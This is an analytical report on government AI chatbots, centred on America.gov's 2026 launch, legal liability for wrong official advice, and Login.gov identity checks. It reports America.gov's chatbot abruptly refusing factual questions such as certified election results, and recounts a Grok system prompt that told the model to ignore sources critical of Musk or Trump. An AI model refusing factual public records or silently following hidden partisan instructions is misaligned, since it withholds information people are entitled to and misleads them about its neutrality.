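Figures on the accuracy of human advice are scarce, and the best known are old. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, placed 420 test calls to the Medicare help line. Staff answered 61% accurately and 29% inaccurately, and the remaining calls produced no answer. The test used only six questions and is more than twenty years old, so it isn't a benchmark for call centers today. But it does show that a chatbot with a 10% error rate is not necessarily worse than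 the person it replaces.

A fair test would give staff and chatbots the same questions. *SNAP scenarios*, a set of 500 questions mainly about California, could help. The questions were chosen according to the types of mistakes that national quality checks find in benefit payments, and the set is designed to test either a model alone or a model working with a person. A worker with a good chatbot might do better than either alone, particularly on questions about one family's case.

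The comparison with web search is also incomplete. GDS did not compare its 2023 pilot with GOV.UK's search because its existing measures of search were unsuitable. Participants in the later pilots told GDS that the chatbot saved them time, and some avoided a phone call. But people who read a GOV.UK page get text that staff have checked, and they may notice an exception that the chatbot would have left out.

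A government must also decide whether its chatbot should search the whole web. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a test by an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Before relaunching, the service generated 287 questions and had its system answer each one twice, once from its own vetted articles and once from the open web. The researchers describe the choice as a trade-off between coverage and trust. A chatbot limited to vetted articles can't answer questions the articles don't cover. A web search will often find something, but the source may be poor.

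GDS says GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. It did not publish the scores with that claim or name the assistants. The claim is plausible because GDS designed the chatbot's search around its own pages. However, commercial assistants improve every few months, so GDS would have to repeat the comparison to keep it current.

Many people will ask a commercial chatbot regardless. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that 70.8% of people in a British survey trusted LLMs at least somewhat for information about public services, though they trusted online search, experts, and friends and family more. A government chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time could therefore still reduce the number of people who act on bad advice if it draws them away from less accurate sources, but it would increase that number if it drew them away from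 more accurate ones.

Some questions also need information that no public chatbot has. In the GOV.UK pilots, some people wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records. GDS is working on a way to transfer these users to staff in the right department within the same conversation.

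## Who controls the answers and who bears the cost of errors

The operator of a chatbot can change its answers without editing any of the web pages it draws on. This may have happened to America.gov on its first day, when it answered questions about the 2020 election and then began refusing to answer them. Under US law, a person who loses money because of a wrong answer usually has to bear the loss.

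### The first two days

Reporters started testing America.gov on September 29, 2026, the day Trump unveiled it, and several of its answers contradicted him. *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives examples. The chatbot said official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome of the 2020 election, which Trump lost to Joe Biden but claims to have won. Asked about a third term, it cited the 22nd Amendment, which bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and said Trump had won in 2016 and 2024. It also attributed recent global warming largely to greenhouse gases from human activity.

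Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) lists more contradictions that CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale found. According to the chatbot, grocery prices had not fallen since January 2025, and official data did not support Trump's claim of $21 trillion in investment.

Some of these answers were less complete than they looked. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the chatbot rebutted Trump's claim that tens of thousands of farms went bankrupt under Biden by citing 139 Chapter 12 bankruptcies in 2023. Chapter 12 is a special procedure for family farmers and fishermen, but farms can also use other kinds of bankruptcy, and 2023 was only one of Biden's four years. The figure makes Trump's claim very hard to believe but does not quite disprove it.

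The chatbot began refusing questions before Trump had finished speaking. When the Associated Press asked again about the 2020 election, it replied that it couldn't answer “political questions”. It gave the same reply when asked whether the House had impeached Trump and whether a jury had convicted him of felonies. *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (Katz, 2026) also reported that afternoon that the chatbot had stopped answering the election question.

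Over the next day, the chatbot gave these answers at some times and not at others. Lotz, the Axios reporter, compared results with colleagues in other states, and the news agency AFP ran its own tests, reported in The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The times below are Eastern.

| Time | What users found |
|---|---|
| September 29, morning | Answers on the 2020 election and grocery prices |
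| September 29, during Trump's speech | Refusals on the election, his impeachments and his convictions |
| September 29, afternoon | Refusals on the election and grocery prices |
| September 29, evening | Answers to Legum's questions again |
| September 30, about 9:15 a.m. | Refusals for Lotz on the election, the Capitol attack of January 6, 2021, and Barack Obama's birthplace |
| September 30, daytime | An answer on the election for Lotz's colleague in Arkansas, but a refusal for AFP |
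| September 30, about 4:45 p.m. | Answers for Lotz on all three of her questions |

Accounts also conflict on inflation. Dale reported that on September 30 the chatbot would no longer discuss Trump's claim that he had inherited the worst inflation in history. On the same day, AFP got a direct answer that official price records did not support the phrase "worst inflation ever". Dale and AFP may have worded the question differently or asked at different times.

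### Explanations for the change

The White House did not explain the refusals. It told reporters that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to provide accurate federal information, without saying whether anyone had changed the chatbot's settings. GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the chatbot's guardrails, the rules and filters that limit what it will answer.

Critics were more definite. Legum wrote that the government had censored the chatbot within hours of its launch. Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" it to stop it debunking Trump. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) has a headline that directly blames the White House, but its text is the same Associated Press report and does not establish who made a change or why.

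There are also innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management, told Lotz that such questions might be so close to the limit of what the model treats as too political that whether it answers is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok, the two models behind the site, might also have different limits, and some users may have received cached answers.

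Chance and the two models could easily account for the mixed results on September 30, when people in different states got different replies within hours of each other. They explain the first day less well, because several newsrooms got a long run of direct answers that morning and then at least three of them got refusals on the same subjects. The cache can't explain that change, because it would only delay a change in the answers. Somebody probably tightened the instructions or a filter during the launch, and quite possibly somebody loosened them again that evening.

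The motive is harder to infer. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that it might be chance, but that the guardrails could also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party. An official might equally have wanted to keep a site about passports and Medicare out of a partisan argument. Democrats were already sharing the chatbot's answers, and Senator Adam Schiff called one of them “a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration”. Either motive would have led to the same refusals. The government has not published a dated history of the chatbot's instructions, which would show what changed and when, and perhaps who approved it.

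### The rule on political content

Scribner reported on launch day that, according to its FAQ page, America.gov does not offer “campaign or party information”. This rule is reasonable for a government service because federal law restricts political activity by government employees, and a public website should not advise people how to vote.

The refusals went well beyond the published rule. The chatbot told Lotz that it did not provide “political commentary, including election results”. But the result of the 2020 election is an official record, and the National Archives publishes the electoral vote, 306 to 232, on its website. Obama's birthplace and the price of groceries are not campaign information either, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes grocery prices every month.

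A better rule would separate records from opinions. The chatbot could give the certified result of an election but decline to discuss whether the winner governed well. It could also report an agency's data and leave the user to compare them with a politician's claim.

A rule that is too broad may also affect people who have no interest in politics. Immigration, student loans and health insurance are fiercely debated, but people also need to ask about them for practical reasons. If a filter blocks questions about grocery prices because the president has talked about them, it could block a question about a new Medicaid rule for the same reason. Nobody appears to have shown that this has happened, but it would be easy to test.

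### Editing pages and editing instructions

Governments have always been able to change the information on their websites. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its page on autism and vaccines to cast doubt on its earlier statement that vaccines do not cause autism. Doctors and reporters quickly compared the new text with archived copies. Both they and the officials who defended the changes could quote the exact words that had changed.

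Changing a chatbot's instructions leaves much less evidence than changing a web page. The operator of an LLM chatbot usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every user's question. Adding one sentence to it, such as an instruction to decline political questions, can alter thousands of answers. Web archives don't capture this edit because no web page changes.

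The government can influence America.gov's answers in at least five ways:

| What the government changes | Effect on the answers | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| A source page | Changes answers that depend on the page | The new text, and often an archived copy of the old one |
| The search ranking | Changes which pages the model reads | Different links, with no notice of the reason |
| The system prompt | Can change answers on any subject | Nothing, unless the operator publishes it |
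| A filter | Blocks certain questions or answers | A refusal, often without the full rule |
| The model | Changes answers in ways the operator may not foresee | Nothing, unless the operator announces it |

If CDC changes a page, America.gov's chatbot may repeat the new version to people who never see the page or its history. The chatbot's link at least lets them trace the statement to CDC.

Developers can publish their chatbots' system prompts, as xAI has done for Grok. In February 2025, users of Grok's public version found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and then started publishing Grok's prompts online. America.gov presumably has its own instructions,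 which the published prompts would not include.

GSA could keep its security rules private, because people who know exactly how a filter works can find ways around it and a government chatbot attracts many attempts at abuse. It could still publish its rules on political content, its preferred sources and the date of each change. Publishing the prompt would leave some things hidden, such as how each company trained its model.

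A university or newsroom could track changes in America.gov's answers by asking it the same 200 questions every day, several times each and from several states, and saving the replies. Repeating each question would help separate a real change from the ordinary variation between answers. This record would not reveal the instructions behind the answers, but it would show within a day or so that something had changed.

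### Promises of accuracy and neutrality

The America.gov order promises accurate, reliable and transparent AI, but the administration does not appear to have published a required accuracy rate or a list of what it must disclose, so it is hard to say what would break that promise. Executive orders almost always include a clause saying that they create no rights enforceable in court, so a user who got a false answer or an unexplained refusal would have little chance of suing under this one. Congress or GSA's inspector general could still investigate.

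The site promises that third parties never influence its accuracy. That promise would cover an advertiser or a company that wanted better treatment, but not the White House, which runs the site. It therefore doesn't address the main worry about the launch, that the White House itself could influence the answers.

Trump had also issued rules on political bias in government AI. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, “Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government”, sets two principles for the LLMs that agencies buy. A model must be truthful when people ask for facts, and must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool. In December 2025, OMB told agencies how to write these principles into their contracts (memorandum M-26-04).

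The blogger robcruise (2026) argued in *America.gov Knew Biden Won. Then It Stopped Answering*, published the day after the launch, that the refusals clashed with the administration's own demand for truthful AI. The argument is only partly convincing, because a chatbot can decline to discuss a subject without saying anything false. But if somebody had instructed the chatbot to avoid facts that embarrassed the president, that would be the kind of partisan judgment the neutrality principle is meant to prevent.

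The principle allows developers to build in such judgments if the user asks for them or can readily see them, so disclosure is important. When Lotz asked about its rules, America.gov's chatbot replied, “I cannot share or reconstruct internal instructions”. Commercial chatbots also commonly refuse to reveal their system prompts, but the refusal leaves users unable to check whether a hidden rule exists.

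The rules also work mainly through contracts. If a company's model fails to comply, an agency can cancel the contract and charge the company for removing the model. This gives Google and Musk's AI business a reason to keep their models neutral. It puts much less pressure on the National Design Studio or GSA, whose staff can add their own instructions to a neutral model.

### Records of instructions and answers

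The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve records of their decisions and activities, and the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request them, with exceptions for matters such as trade secrets. GSA's copies of America.gov's instructions are very likely federal records, because they document how the agency runs a public service. Old versions matter as much as the current one, because without them nobody could reconstruct what the chatbot was supposed to do on the afternoon of September 29.

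The National Design Studio is part of the Executive Office of the President. Some offices there fall under the Presidential Records Act, which closes their records to public requests until at least five years after the president leaves office. For Trump's current term, that would be January 2034. Whether the act covers the studio's work on America.gov may depend on how much independent authority the studio has, and a court might have to decide. If GSA holds its own copies, people could request those much sooner.

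Whether an agency must keep individual answers is less clear. Agencies do not have to keep all information forever, and most answers about park passes have no lasting value. America.gov also limits what it stores about users' questions, which protects their privacy but may leave no official copy of a harmful answer.

Montana's securities and insurance regulator (CSI), by contrast, records people's conversations with its chatbot and warns that they may be public records under state law, according to its *Terms of Service*. Keeping these records makes complaints easier to investigate, but someone who describes an illness while asking about insurance might find the conversation in a public file. This is presumably why the regulator tells people not to enter personal information.

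America.gov could avoid most of this conflict by offering users a file at the end of each conversation that records the question, the answer, the links, the date and the version of the instructions. GSA would not have to keep a copy. For now, the safest option for someone with a serious question is to take a screenshot.

### Federal Crop Insurance v. Merrill

A screenshot can prove what the government told someone, but it may not help them much. If a customer reasonably relies on a company's misleading statement, a court may hold the company to it under a doctrine called estoppel, but American courts very rarely apply it to the federal government.

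In the leading early case, the Merrill brothers applied in 1945 to the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation, a government body, to insure 460 acres of wheat on an Idaho farm. They told its local committee that they had planted winter wheat on 400 of those acres and were reseeding them with spring wheat. The committee told them that the whole crop was insurable, and the corporation accepted their application. Drought then destroyed most of the wheat.

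The corporation refused to pay for the loss because its regulations did not allow insurance on reseeded wheat. The brothers had never seen this rule, and the local committee evidently did not know it. But the corporation had published it in the Federal Register.

The Supreme Court ruled against the farmers in 1947, by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent has no authority for what he promises. The rules published in the Federal Register bound the brothers whether or not they had read them. In dissent, Justice Robert Jackson called it absurd to assume that farmers know what the Federal Register contains, and wrote that a farmer who tried to keep up with it would never have time to plant any crops.

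America.gov strengthens Jackson's point. The government built the site because people can't be expected to search its tens of thousands of websites, yet under *Merrill* the law still treats them as knowing federal rules once they are published.

### OPM v. Richmond

Charles Richmond had worked as a welder for the Navy in San Diego until poor eyesight forced him to retire. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal pensions, approved a disability annuity for him. He could take another job, but he would lose the annuity if his earnings reached 80% of the current pay for his old job.

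Until 1982, a retired worker lost the annuity only after exceeding the limit in two years in a row. Congress then changed the law so that a single year was enough.

Richmond drove a school bus and earned an average of $12,494 a year from 1982 to 1985, which kept him under the limit. In 1986 he had a chance to work overtime, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist explained the old two-year rule and gave him an OPM document that stated it. The document had been right in 1981, but nobody had replaced it. When Richmond asked again in January 1987, the Navy office repeated the mistake.

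Richmond took the overtime and earned $19,936 in 1986. Under the old rule, he could have gone over the limit that year and kept his annuity, as long as he stayed under it in 1985 and 1987. Under the rule in force, OPM stopped the annuity on June 30, 1987, and restored it at the start of 1988. He lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

Richmond sued for the money and won in the federal appeals court, but the Supreme Court reversed in 1990 by seven votes to two. The Constitution allows the government to spend money from the Treasury only as Congress has authorized. Congress had not authorized an annuity for someone in his position, and a clerk's mistake could not create one. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned for the majority that otherwise officials could in effect spend money that Congress had refused to give them.

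Richmond did almost everything a careful user of America.gov could do. He asked about his own circumstances, obtained an official document, and went back later to check. But one agency relied on another agency's outdated page, and a retrieval system can easily make the same mistake.

The Court also worried that if the government had to pay for bad advice, agencies might give less advice or control it so strictly that the public lost useful information. This concern is serious for a free service that answers millions of questions. It is less persuasive about who should bear the loss in a single case, because the government can spread the cost across all taxpayers, while someone living on a disability pension may struggle to absorb $3,993.

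### Exceptions for people who receive bad advice

The Court did not rule out estoppel in every case, and other laws offer some protection. Courts have sometimes refused to let the government punish people for acts that the responsible officials had told them were legal. But the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence, excludes claims based on misrepresentation, so a person who loses money because of bad official advice usually can't recover it under the Act.

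Congress can also write a remedy for a specific kind of error. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security employee wrongly told a mother that she did not qualify for a benefit, so she left without applying. The Supreme Court refused to make up the payments she had missed. Under a 1989 law, the Social Security Administration can now treat people as if they had applied on the day its misinformation kept them from applying.

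This remedy may not cover America.gov. SSA's regulation applies only if the misinformation came from an SSA employee acting in an official capacity. GSA operates America.gov, and a chatbot is not an employee.

Suppose a widow caring for a young child asks America.gov whether she qualifies for a survivor's benefit of $1,000 a month, and it wrongly answers no. She applies two years later, after a friend corrects the mistake. SSA can generally pay this benefit for up to six months before an application, so she loses the other 18 months, or $18,000. If an SSA employee had given her the same wrong answer, and she could prove it, she might still receive that money. Congress or SSA could close this gap by treating wrong answers from the government's official chatbot the same way as wrong answers from an employee.

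Tax law has a similar gap. It protects some people who relied on written advice from the IRS from penalties, but they still owe the tax. *America.gov Is Live. Here's What It Can (and Can't) Do* (Kniep, 2026) reports that the site invites people to upload a confusing IRS letter and have it explained in plain English. Some IRS letters give the recipient 90 days to challenge a tax bill in the Tax Court before paying. If the IRS prints a deadline in the letter that is too late, the law lets the taxpayer rely on it. That protection does not cover a taxpayer who relies on a chatbot's misreading of a correct date.

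### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada had less success when it tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he visited the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot told him that he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days.

The same reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow such requests after the trip. Moffatt bought his tickets, applied within the 90 days and sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada admitted that the words were misleading but refused to refund the difference.

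Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he described as "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 he found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

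Rivers and the *Merrill* majority reached opposite conclusions about whether a correct rule published elsewhere counts against someone who received wrong information. Rivers found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not, even though the chatbot had linked him to the right page. The Merrill brothers lost because the government had printed the rule in a journal, even though they had never opened it.

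As a Canadian small-claims ruling, the decision does not bind other courts in Canada and has no force in the United States, although it is often cited as proof that organizations are responsible for what their chatbots say. The dispute also concerned a company's own money. Air Canada was free to give Moffatt a discount against its policy, whereas OPM had no legal power to pay Richmond an annuity that Congress had ended.

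Air Canada's chatbot gave its answer before ChatGPT was released, so it was probably not an LLM. But the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology. A company has to take reasonable care that the information on its website is right, whether a person, a script or a model produced it.

### Automated legal guidance

Blank and Osofsky, the law professors who tested the immigration chatbot Emma, argue that tools like it, which they call “automated legal guidance,” not only make occasional errors but also make the law look simpler than it is. They call it “simplexity” when the government explains a complex law in simple terms without mentioning the complexity or changing the law to remove it.

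They describe three ways this happens: the guidance may present a disputed rule as settled, add the agency's own interpretation to the law, or leave out exceptions. The IRS tool's answer about the car salesman's business degree did the first.

Official leaflets have always simplified the law. Blank and Osofsky argue that automated tools make the problem worse because their answers seem personal, arrive immediately and contain few qualifications. Readers of a leaflet have to decide whether its general rule fits them, but when a chatbot has asked about their circumstances, its answer already seems to take those into account.

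The harm also falls more heavily on people without advisers. A wealthy taxpayer can pay a lawyer to find the exceptions that a simple answer leaves out, and the lawyer may know that the answer does not bind the government. People without advisers are more likely to accept the simple answer. If it is too strict, they may give up money or a legal right, and if it is too generous, the agency can apply the real rule to them later.

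The main reply to this argument is that most people would otherwise get no advice. In a 2022 study, the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, found that low-income Americans received too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A person who can't afford a lawyer may have to choose between using a chatbot, waiting a long time on the phone and guessing. Blank and Osofsky accept that automated guidance has benefits, including speed and low cost.

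The reply is a good reason to offer a chatbot, but it doesn't justify leaving all the risk with the user. LLMs also weaken the case for simple answers. Staff who write a stored answer must choose one version for everyone, whereas a model can give a short answer and then mention the exception that seems most relevant. It can also tell a user when the law is disputed, if its sources mention the dispute.

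In June 2022 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on their procedures, adopted Recommendation 2022-3 on automated legal guidance. The recommendation drew on a study by Blank and Osofsky. It is not binding and was written mainly with older tools in mind, but much of it fits America.gov well. The table compares some of its advice with what appeared to be public about the site in early October 2026, just after its launch.

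| Recommendation to agencies | America.gov |
|---|---|
| Keep other ways for people to get information | The order keeps phone, mail and in-person service, as Kniep reports |
| Give access to the underlying law | Links to official pages, which may only summarize the law |
| Publish the procedures for designing and reviewing the tool | None found |
| Let users report errors | Users can suggest new features; no published system for correcting errors found |
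| Let users obtain a written record with the date and time | No such feature announced |
| State whether good-faith reliance protects users from penalties | No policy found |

The last item is a practical compromise. Agencies often have discretion over fines and late fees, so they could waive them for people who can show that they followed an answer from America.gov. This would avoid the main problem in *Richmond* because it would not let a chatbot award benefits that Congress has not authorized. Agencies would need to verify the records, because anyone can fake a screenshot. The government would lose some revenue, but the waivers would give it a list of errors that had caused harm.

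### America.gov's disclaimers

The site advises people to double-check important information, and the chatbot adds that it can't give legal, tax or investment advice. But the chatbot does not always keep to that limit. In its answer about a third term, it stated a constitutional rule, applied it to Trump's two election victories and added, “I am not giving legal advice”. If a lawyer applied a rule to a client's circumstances in this way, most people would call it legal advice.

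A disclaimer also adds less legal protection for the government than for a company. Air Canada might have had a better defense if its chatbot had clearly told Moffatt to confirm the refund policy before he bought a ticket. The federal government hardly needs a warning on America.gov to avoid paying for the site's mistakes, because *Merrill* and *Richmond* already protect it. Montana's agency goes further, providing its answers "as-is" and disclaiming liability for any damage they cause. How much this adds to the state's existing protection depends on Montana law.

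America.gov's warnings are therefore useful mainly to the user, and general warnings are easy to ignore. New York put warnings on its MyCity chatbot while promoting it as a source of trusted information. The White House similarly introduced America.gov, despite its warnings, as a place to get an up-to-date answer to any question. People told that the site will save them from searching government websites are unlikely to search those websites to check its answers.

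The *Rules of Behavior* for USAi, a GSA service that gives federal agencies access to AI models, also make each user responsible for reviewing any work that includes a model's output. This is sensible for a federal employee who knows the subject and can ask a colleague. In practice, members of the public have the same duty, but they know less about the subject and have more to lose from an error.

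Specific warnings would be more useful than general ones. If Richmond had asked a chatbot about his overtime, a reminder to verify important information would not have helped him much, since he was already trying to do that. The chatbot would have helped him more by explaining that Congress changed the earnings rule in 1982 and that a single year over the limit could now stop his annuity, and by advising him to ask OPM rather than the Navy before accepting the extra work.

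## Signing in: Login.gov, GOV.UK Verify and GOV.UK One Login

America.gov can explain a federal rule to anyone, but it can't safely show people their benefits or change them without knowing who they are. Suppose a retired man wants the Social Security Administration (SSA) to pay his benefit into a new bank account. SSA has reported thefts in which someone impersonated a beneficiary online and redirected the money, but an identity check strict enough to prevent this may also keep the man from making the change himself.

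Login.gov will check users' identities for America.gov. Britain has built two such services. The first, GOV.UK Verify, fell far short of its targets and closed. The second, GOV.UK One Login, is now replacing departments' separate accounts.

### Authentication

To open a Login.gov account, a user enters an email address, chooses a password and picks a second way to confirm later sign-ins, such as a code sent by text message. On later visits, the user enters the password and a new code, so someone who has stolen only the password can't get in.

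But the man could have opened the account under any name, so authentication alone is enough for saving a half-finished job application but not for redirecting a pension.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for federal agencies, defines three identity assurance levels (IALs) for the further check. IAL1 requires no link to a real person. IAL2 requires evidence such as a passport or driver's license and an online or in-person check that it belongs to the applicant. IAL3 requires the applicant's physical presence and a trained representative. Each agency chooses a level based on how sensitive its records are and how much harm an impostor could do.

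### Identity proofing

Identity proofing has three stages. In *Identity Verification*, her testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Cruz Cain (2026) explains them using an applicant called John Smith. The first stage, resolution, determines which of the thousands of John Smiths he claims to be. Validation checks that his documents are genuine and his details are current. Verification checks that the applicant is that John Smith and not, for example, someone who found his wallet.

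For the retired man, Login.gov's online process runs roughly as follows:

1. He photographs the front and back of his driver's license or state ID card and enters his Social Security number.
2. LexisNexis, a company that sells identity data, examines the image for security features and signs of tampering.
3. LexisNexis checks that the details all belong to one person.
4. A service of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators checks the license data.
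5. LexisNexis checks that he is the owner of his phone account.
6. He enters his password again, which Login.gov uses to encrypt his details.

Cruz Cain describes this process as non-biometric, meaning it does not compare faces. The *Login.gov Program Roadmap* (2025) also lists an enhanced service that meets IAL2. For that service, the man takes a photograph of himself, and software compares it with the one on his license.

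### Why identity proofing excludes more people

Almost anyone with an email address and a phone can pass authentication. Identity proofing requires documents, records, a phone account and sometimes a face match, and honest people can fail any of these checks.

One in ten American adults has no valid driver's license or state ID, according to the roadmap. Login.gov now accepts passports too, but 6% of adults, roughly 16 million people, have neither a license nor a passport.

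A valid license may not be enough if other records disagree with it. A woman who has just married may have one surname on her license and another in a data company's files, and a man who moves often may have several old addresses on file but no current one. Young adults and recent immigrants may hardly appear in the files. The roadmap uses the 14% of adults who are "underbanked" to gauge how many people lack good records. This is a loose measure, because most underbanked people have a bank account and also use check cashers or similar services.

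The phone check can also fail if the applicant has no phone account in their own name. This is true of many people with prepaid phones, and of the retired man if he is on his daughter's family plan. A face match also requires a working camera and a photograph that still looks like the applicant.

These failures add up. Suppose four checks each wrongly reject 5% of honest applicants, and that failing one does not make failing another more likely. The share who pass all four is:

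0.95^4 = 0.815, or about 81%

Nearly one honest applicant in five would fail, although each check is 95% reliable. These rates are assumed, not measured from Login.gov.

People can also finish the process at one of more than 18,000 post offices. This helps someone whose camera is poor or whose upload fails, but not someone without ID, because the clerk has to see the document. Login.gov also runs its record checks before issuing the barcode that the person takes to the counter.

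Clerks turn away 1% of the people who come, which the roadmap describes as in line with expectations. That figure excludes people who failed an earlier check or stayed home because they had no ID. The roadmap gives no overall pass rate, but it includes plans for an alternative route for people who can't pass the usual checks or reach a post office.

### Login.gov's growth and agencies' reluctance

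Login.gov was created because Congress required a single sign-on platform for federal websites. Officials planned it under President Barack Obama, and GSA launched it in 2017, during Trump's first term, according to FedScoop's *OMB issues anticipated memo enforcing Login-dot-gov use* (2026). In 2021 it received about $187 million from a federal fund for modernizing technology.

Login.gov has grown quickly. When GSA made its IAL2 service generally available, people were signing in to over 500 applications more than 300 million times a year, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Debuts IAL2-Compliant Identity Assurance Offering for Login.gov*. By December 2025, Login.gov had more than 100 million accounts and 500 million sign-ins a year, across over 700 sites and services at 54 agencies and states. Some agencies use it only for authentication, and a person can open more than one account, so these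 accounts do not represent 100 million verified people.

Many agencies joined slowly or also kept other systems. GAO asked 21 agencies about Login.gov for a 2024 report. Twelve complained that it did not meet the IAL2 standard, nine reported technical problems such as high failure rates and weak fraud controls, and eight objected to how GSA charged for it. The Department of Labor could not see sign-ins to its applications in real time, which it considered essential for spotting attacks, according to Biometric Update's *US congressional investigator specifies Login.gov's persistent technical issues*.

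Price mattered most to agencies that checked few identities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission checks only about 200 a year and chose the credit bureau Experian over Login.gov, according to Biometric Update's *Login.gov stumbles in federal effort to modernize digital identity*. By December 2025 GSA had lowered its minimum charge to $2,500 a month. At that price, 200 checks a year would still cost the commission $150 each. A large agency would pay $3 for the first check on an active user, or $1 a year if another agency had already paid for that check. GSA cut prices again in July 2026.

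### The 2023 finding and the repairs

In March 2023, GSA's inspector general reported that GSA officials had misled agencies by claiming that Login.gov met the IAL2 standard when it did not, according to Nextgov's *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites*. Login.gov did not physically or biometrically compare applicants with the photographs on their IDs. At one point GSA stopped trying to comply but kept telling agencies that the service complied. GSA had billed them more than $10 million, according to Biometric Update's *US GSA gets caught fibbing about Login.gov identity verification compliance*.

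GSA had said publicly that it avoided face matching because the technology might work less well for some groups of people. That was a good reason to leave the feature out, but it did not justify telling agencies that the service met the standard. An agency that believed the claim might have protected sensitive records with a weaker check than it had paid for.

GSA has since fixed most of these problems. It tested face matching in 2024, began offering a compliant service that October and opened the remote version to all users in March 2025. Kantara, an outside assessor, confirmed that the service met the standard. GSA also began testing Login.gov's data backups annually, after GAO warned that an untested backup could fail when needed.

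In May 2025, GSA disclosed that suspected fraudulent accounts had passed the new IAL2 process. Its anti-fraud team found signs of fraud in all the accounts it investigated and expected the attempts to become much more sophisticated. GSA has also not followed GAO's recommendation to agree with agencies on dates for fixing the technical problems they reported. This was the only GAO recommendation still open in July 2026.

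NIST published a new version of the standard in July 2025, and GSA was still working to meet it at the end of that year. Agencies should therefore ask which version a claim of compliance refers to.

### Memorandum M-26-18

Vought ordered wider use of Login.gov in August 2026, when several of the agencies' complaints were still recent. His memorandum calls it the “universal sign-on” but does not make it the only sign-on.

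Vought requires agencies to offer Login.gov as an authentication option wherever individuals sign in to a covered public website. Agencies must also use Login.gov for identity proofing unless they determine that it does not suit a particular service's users, risks or operations. An agency that can't offer Login.gov by the deadline must explain why to OMB, and its head must personally certify the explanation and share it with committees of Congress.

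The memorandum exempts websites for organizations, the Department of War, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, and websites that serve only people acting for someone else. This last exemption could matter a lot to families. If the retired man's daughter manages his benefits, she needs a lawful way to act for him through her own account. Without one, she will probably use his password, which defeats the purpose of checking who is signing in.

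Agencies may use commercial providers such as ID.me and CLEAR where Login.gov can't fully meet a need, for example with young people or Americans abroad who have few official records. They may also keep these providers where switching would burden many existing users. Agencies must phase out any service that fits neither exception, and make Login.gov the default for new accounts where it can serve the user. Medicare.gov already lets people choose between Login.gov and commercial services.

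The main deadlines are as follows:

| Deadline | Who must act | Task |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2026 | Agencies | List every public website that has sign-in |
| December 29, 2026 | NIST | Publish help with assessing identity risks |
| February 27, 2027 | GSA | Publish a best-practice guide and hold a day for commercial suppliers |
| April 28, 2027 | Agencies | Assess the risks of their services and choose assurance levels |
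| August 31, 2027 | Agencies with high-impact services | Offer Login.gov on those services' covered websites, or explain why not |
| End of February 2028 | The same agencies | Report how many people use each sign-in service and how well it works |
| August 31, 2028 | All covered agencies | Offer Login.gov on the remaining websites, or explain why not |

America.gov could therefore begin to accept forms in early 2027 before some agencies have decided how strictly to check the identity of people who submit them. The reports due in 2028 may be the most useful part of the plan. Vought instructs agencies to monitor fraud, pass rates, how long people take and how many give up. If OMB publishes those figures, the public will be able to see whether Login.gov is stopping thieves or mainly excluding legitimate users with old phones.

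### GOV.UK Verify

A low pass rate hurt GOV.UK Verify, Britain's shared sign-in system. The Government Digital Service (GDS) launched the system fully in 2016 and aimed for 25 million users by 2020.

Verify users chose a private company, such as Experian, Barclays or the Post Office, to check their identity. A central hub then passed the result to the government department. GDS designed the hub so that the company did not learn which service the user wanted and the department did not learn which company had done the check. The government had scrapped a national identity card scheme in 2010, and this arrangement avoided a new central register of citizens.

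The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, published its investigation of Verify in March 2019:

| Measure | Expected | Found in February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million |
| People who passed the identity check | 90% | 48% |
| Government services using Verify | 46 by March 2018 | 19 |

The auditors projected that Verify would have 5.4 million users by 2020 if sign-ups continued at the same pace. The 48% success rate overstated Verify's performance because it did not count people who gave up before finishing.

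The problem was worst for people who most needed the service. Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay, relied on Verify for online identity checks, but only 38% of the claimants who tried it succeeded. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions had to check the rest by other means. Many people who claim benefits have little credit history, no passport or no stable address, so the companies had few records to check them against.

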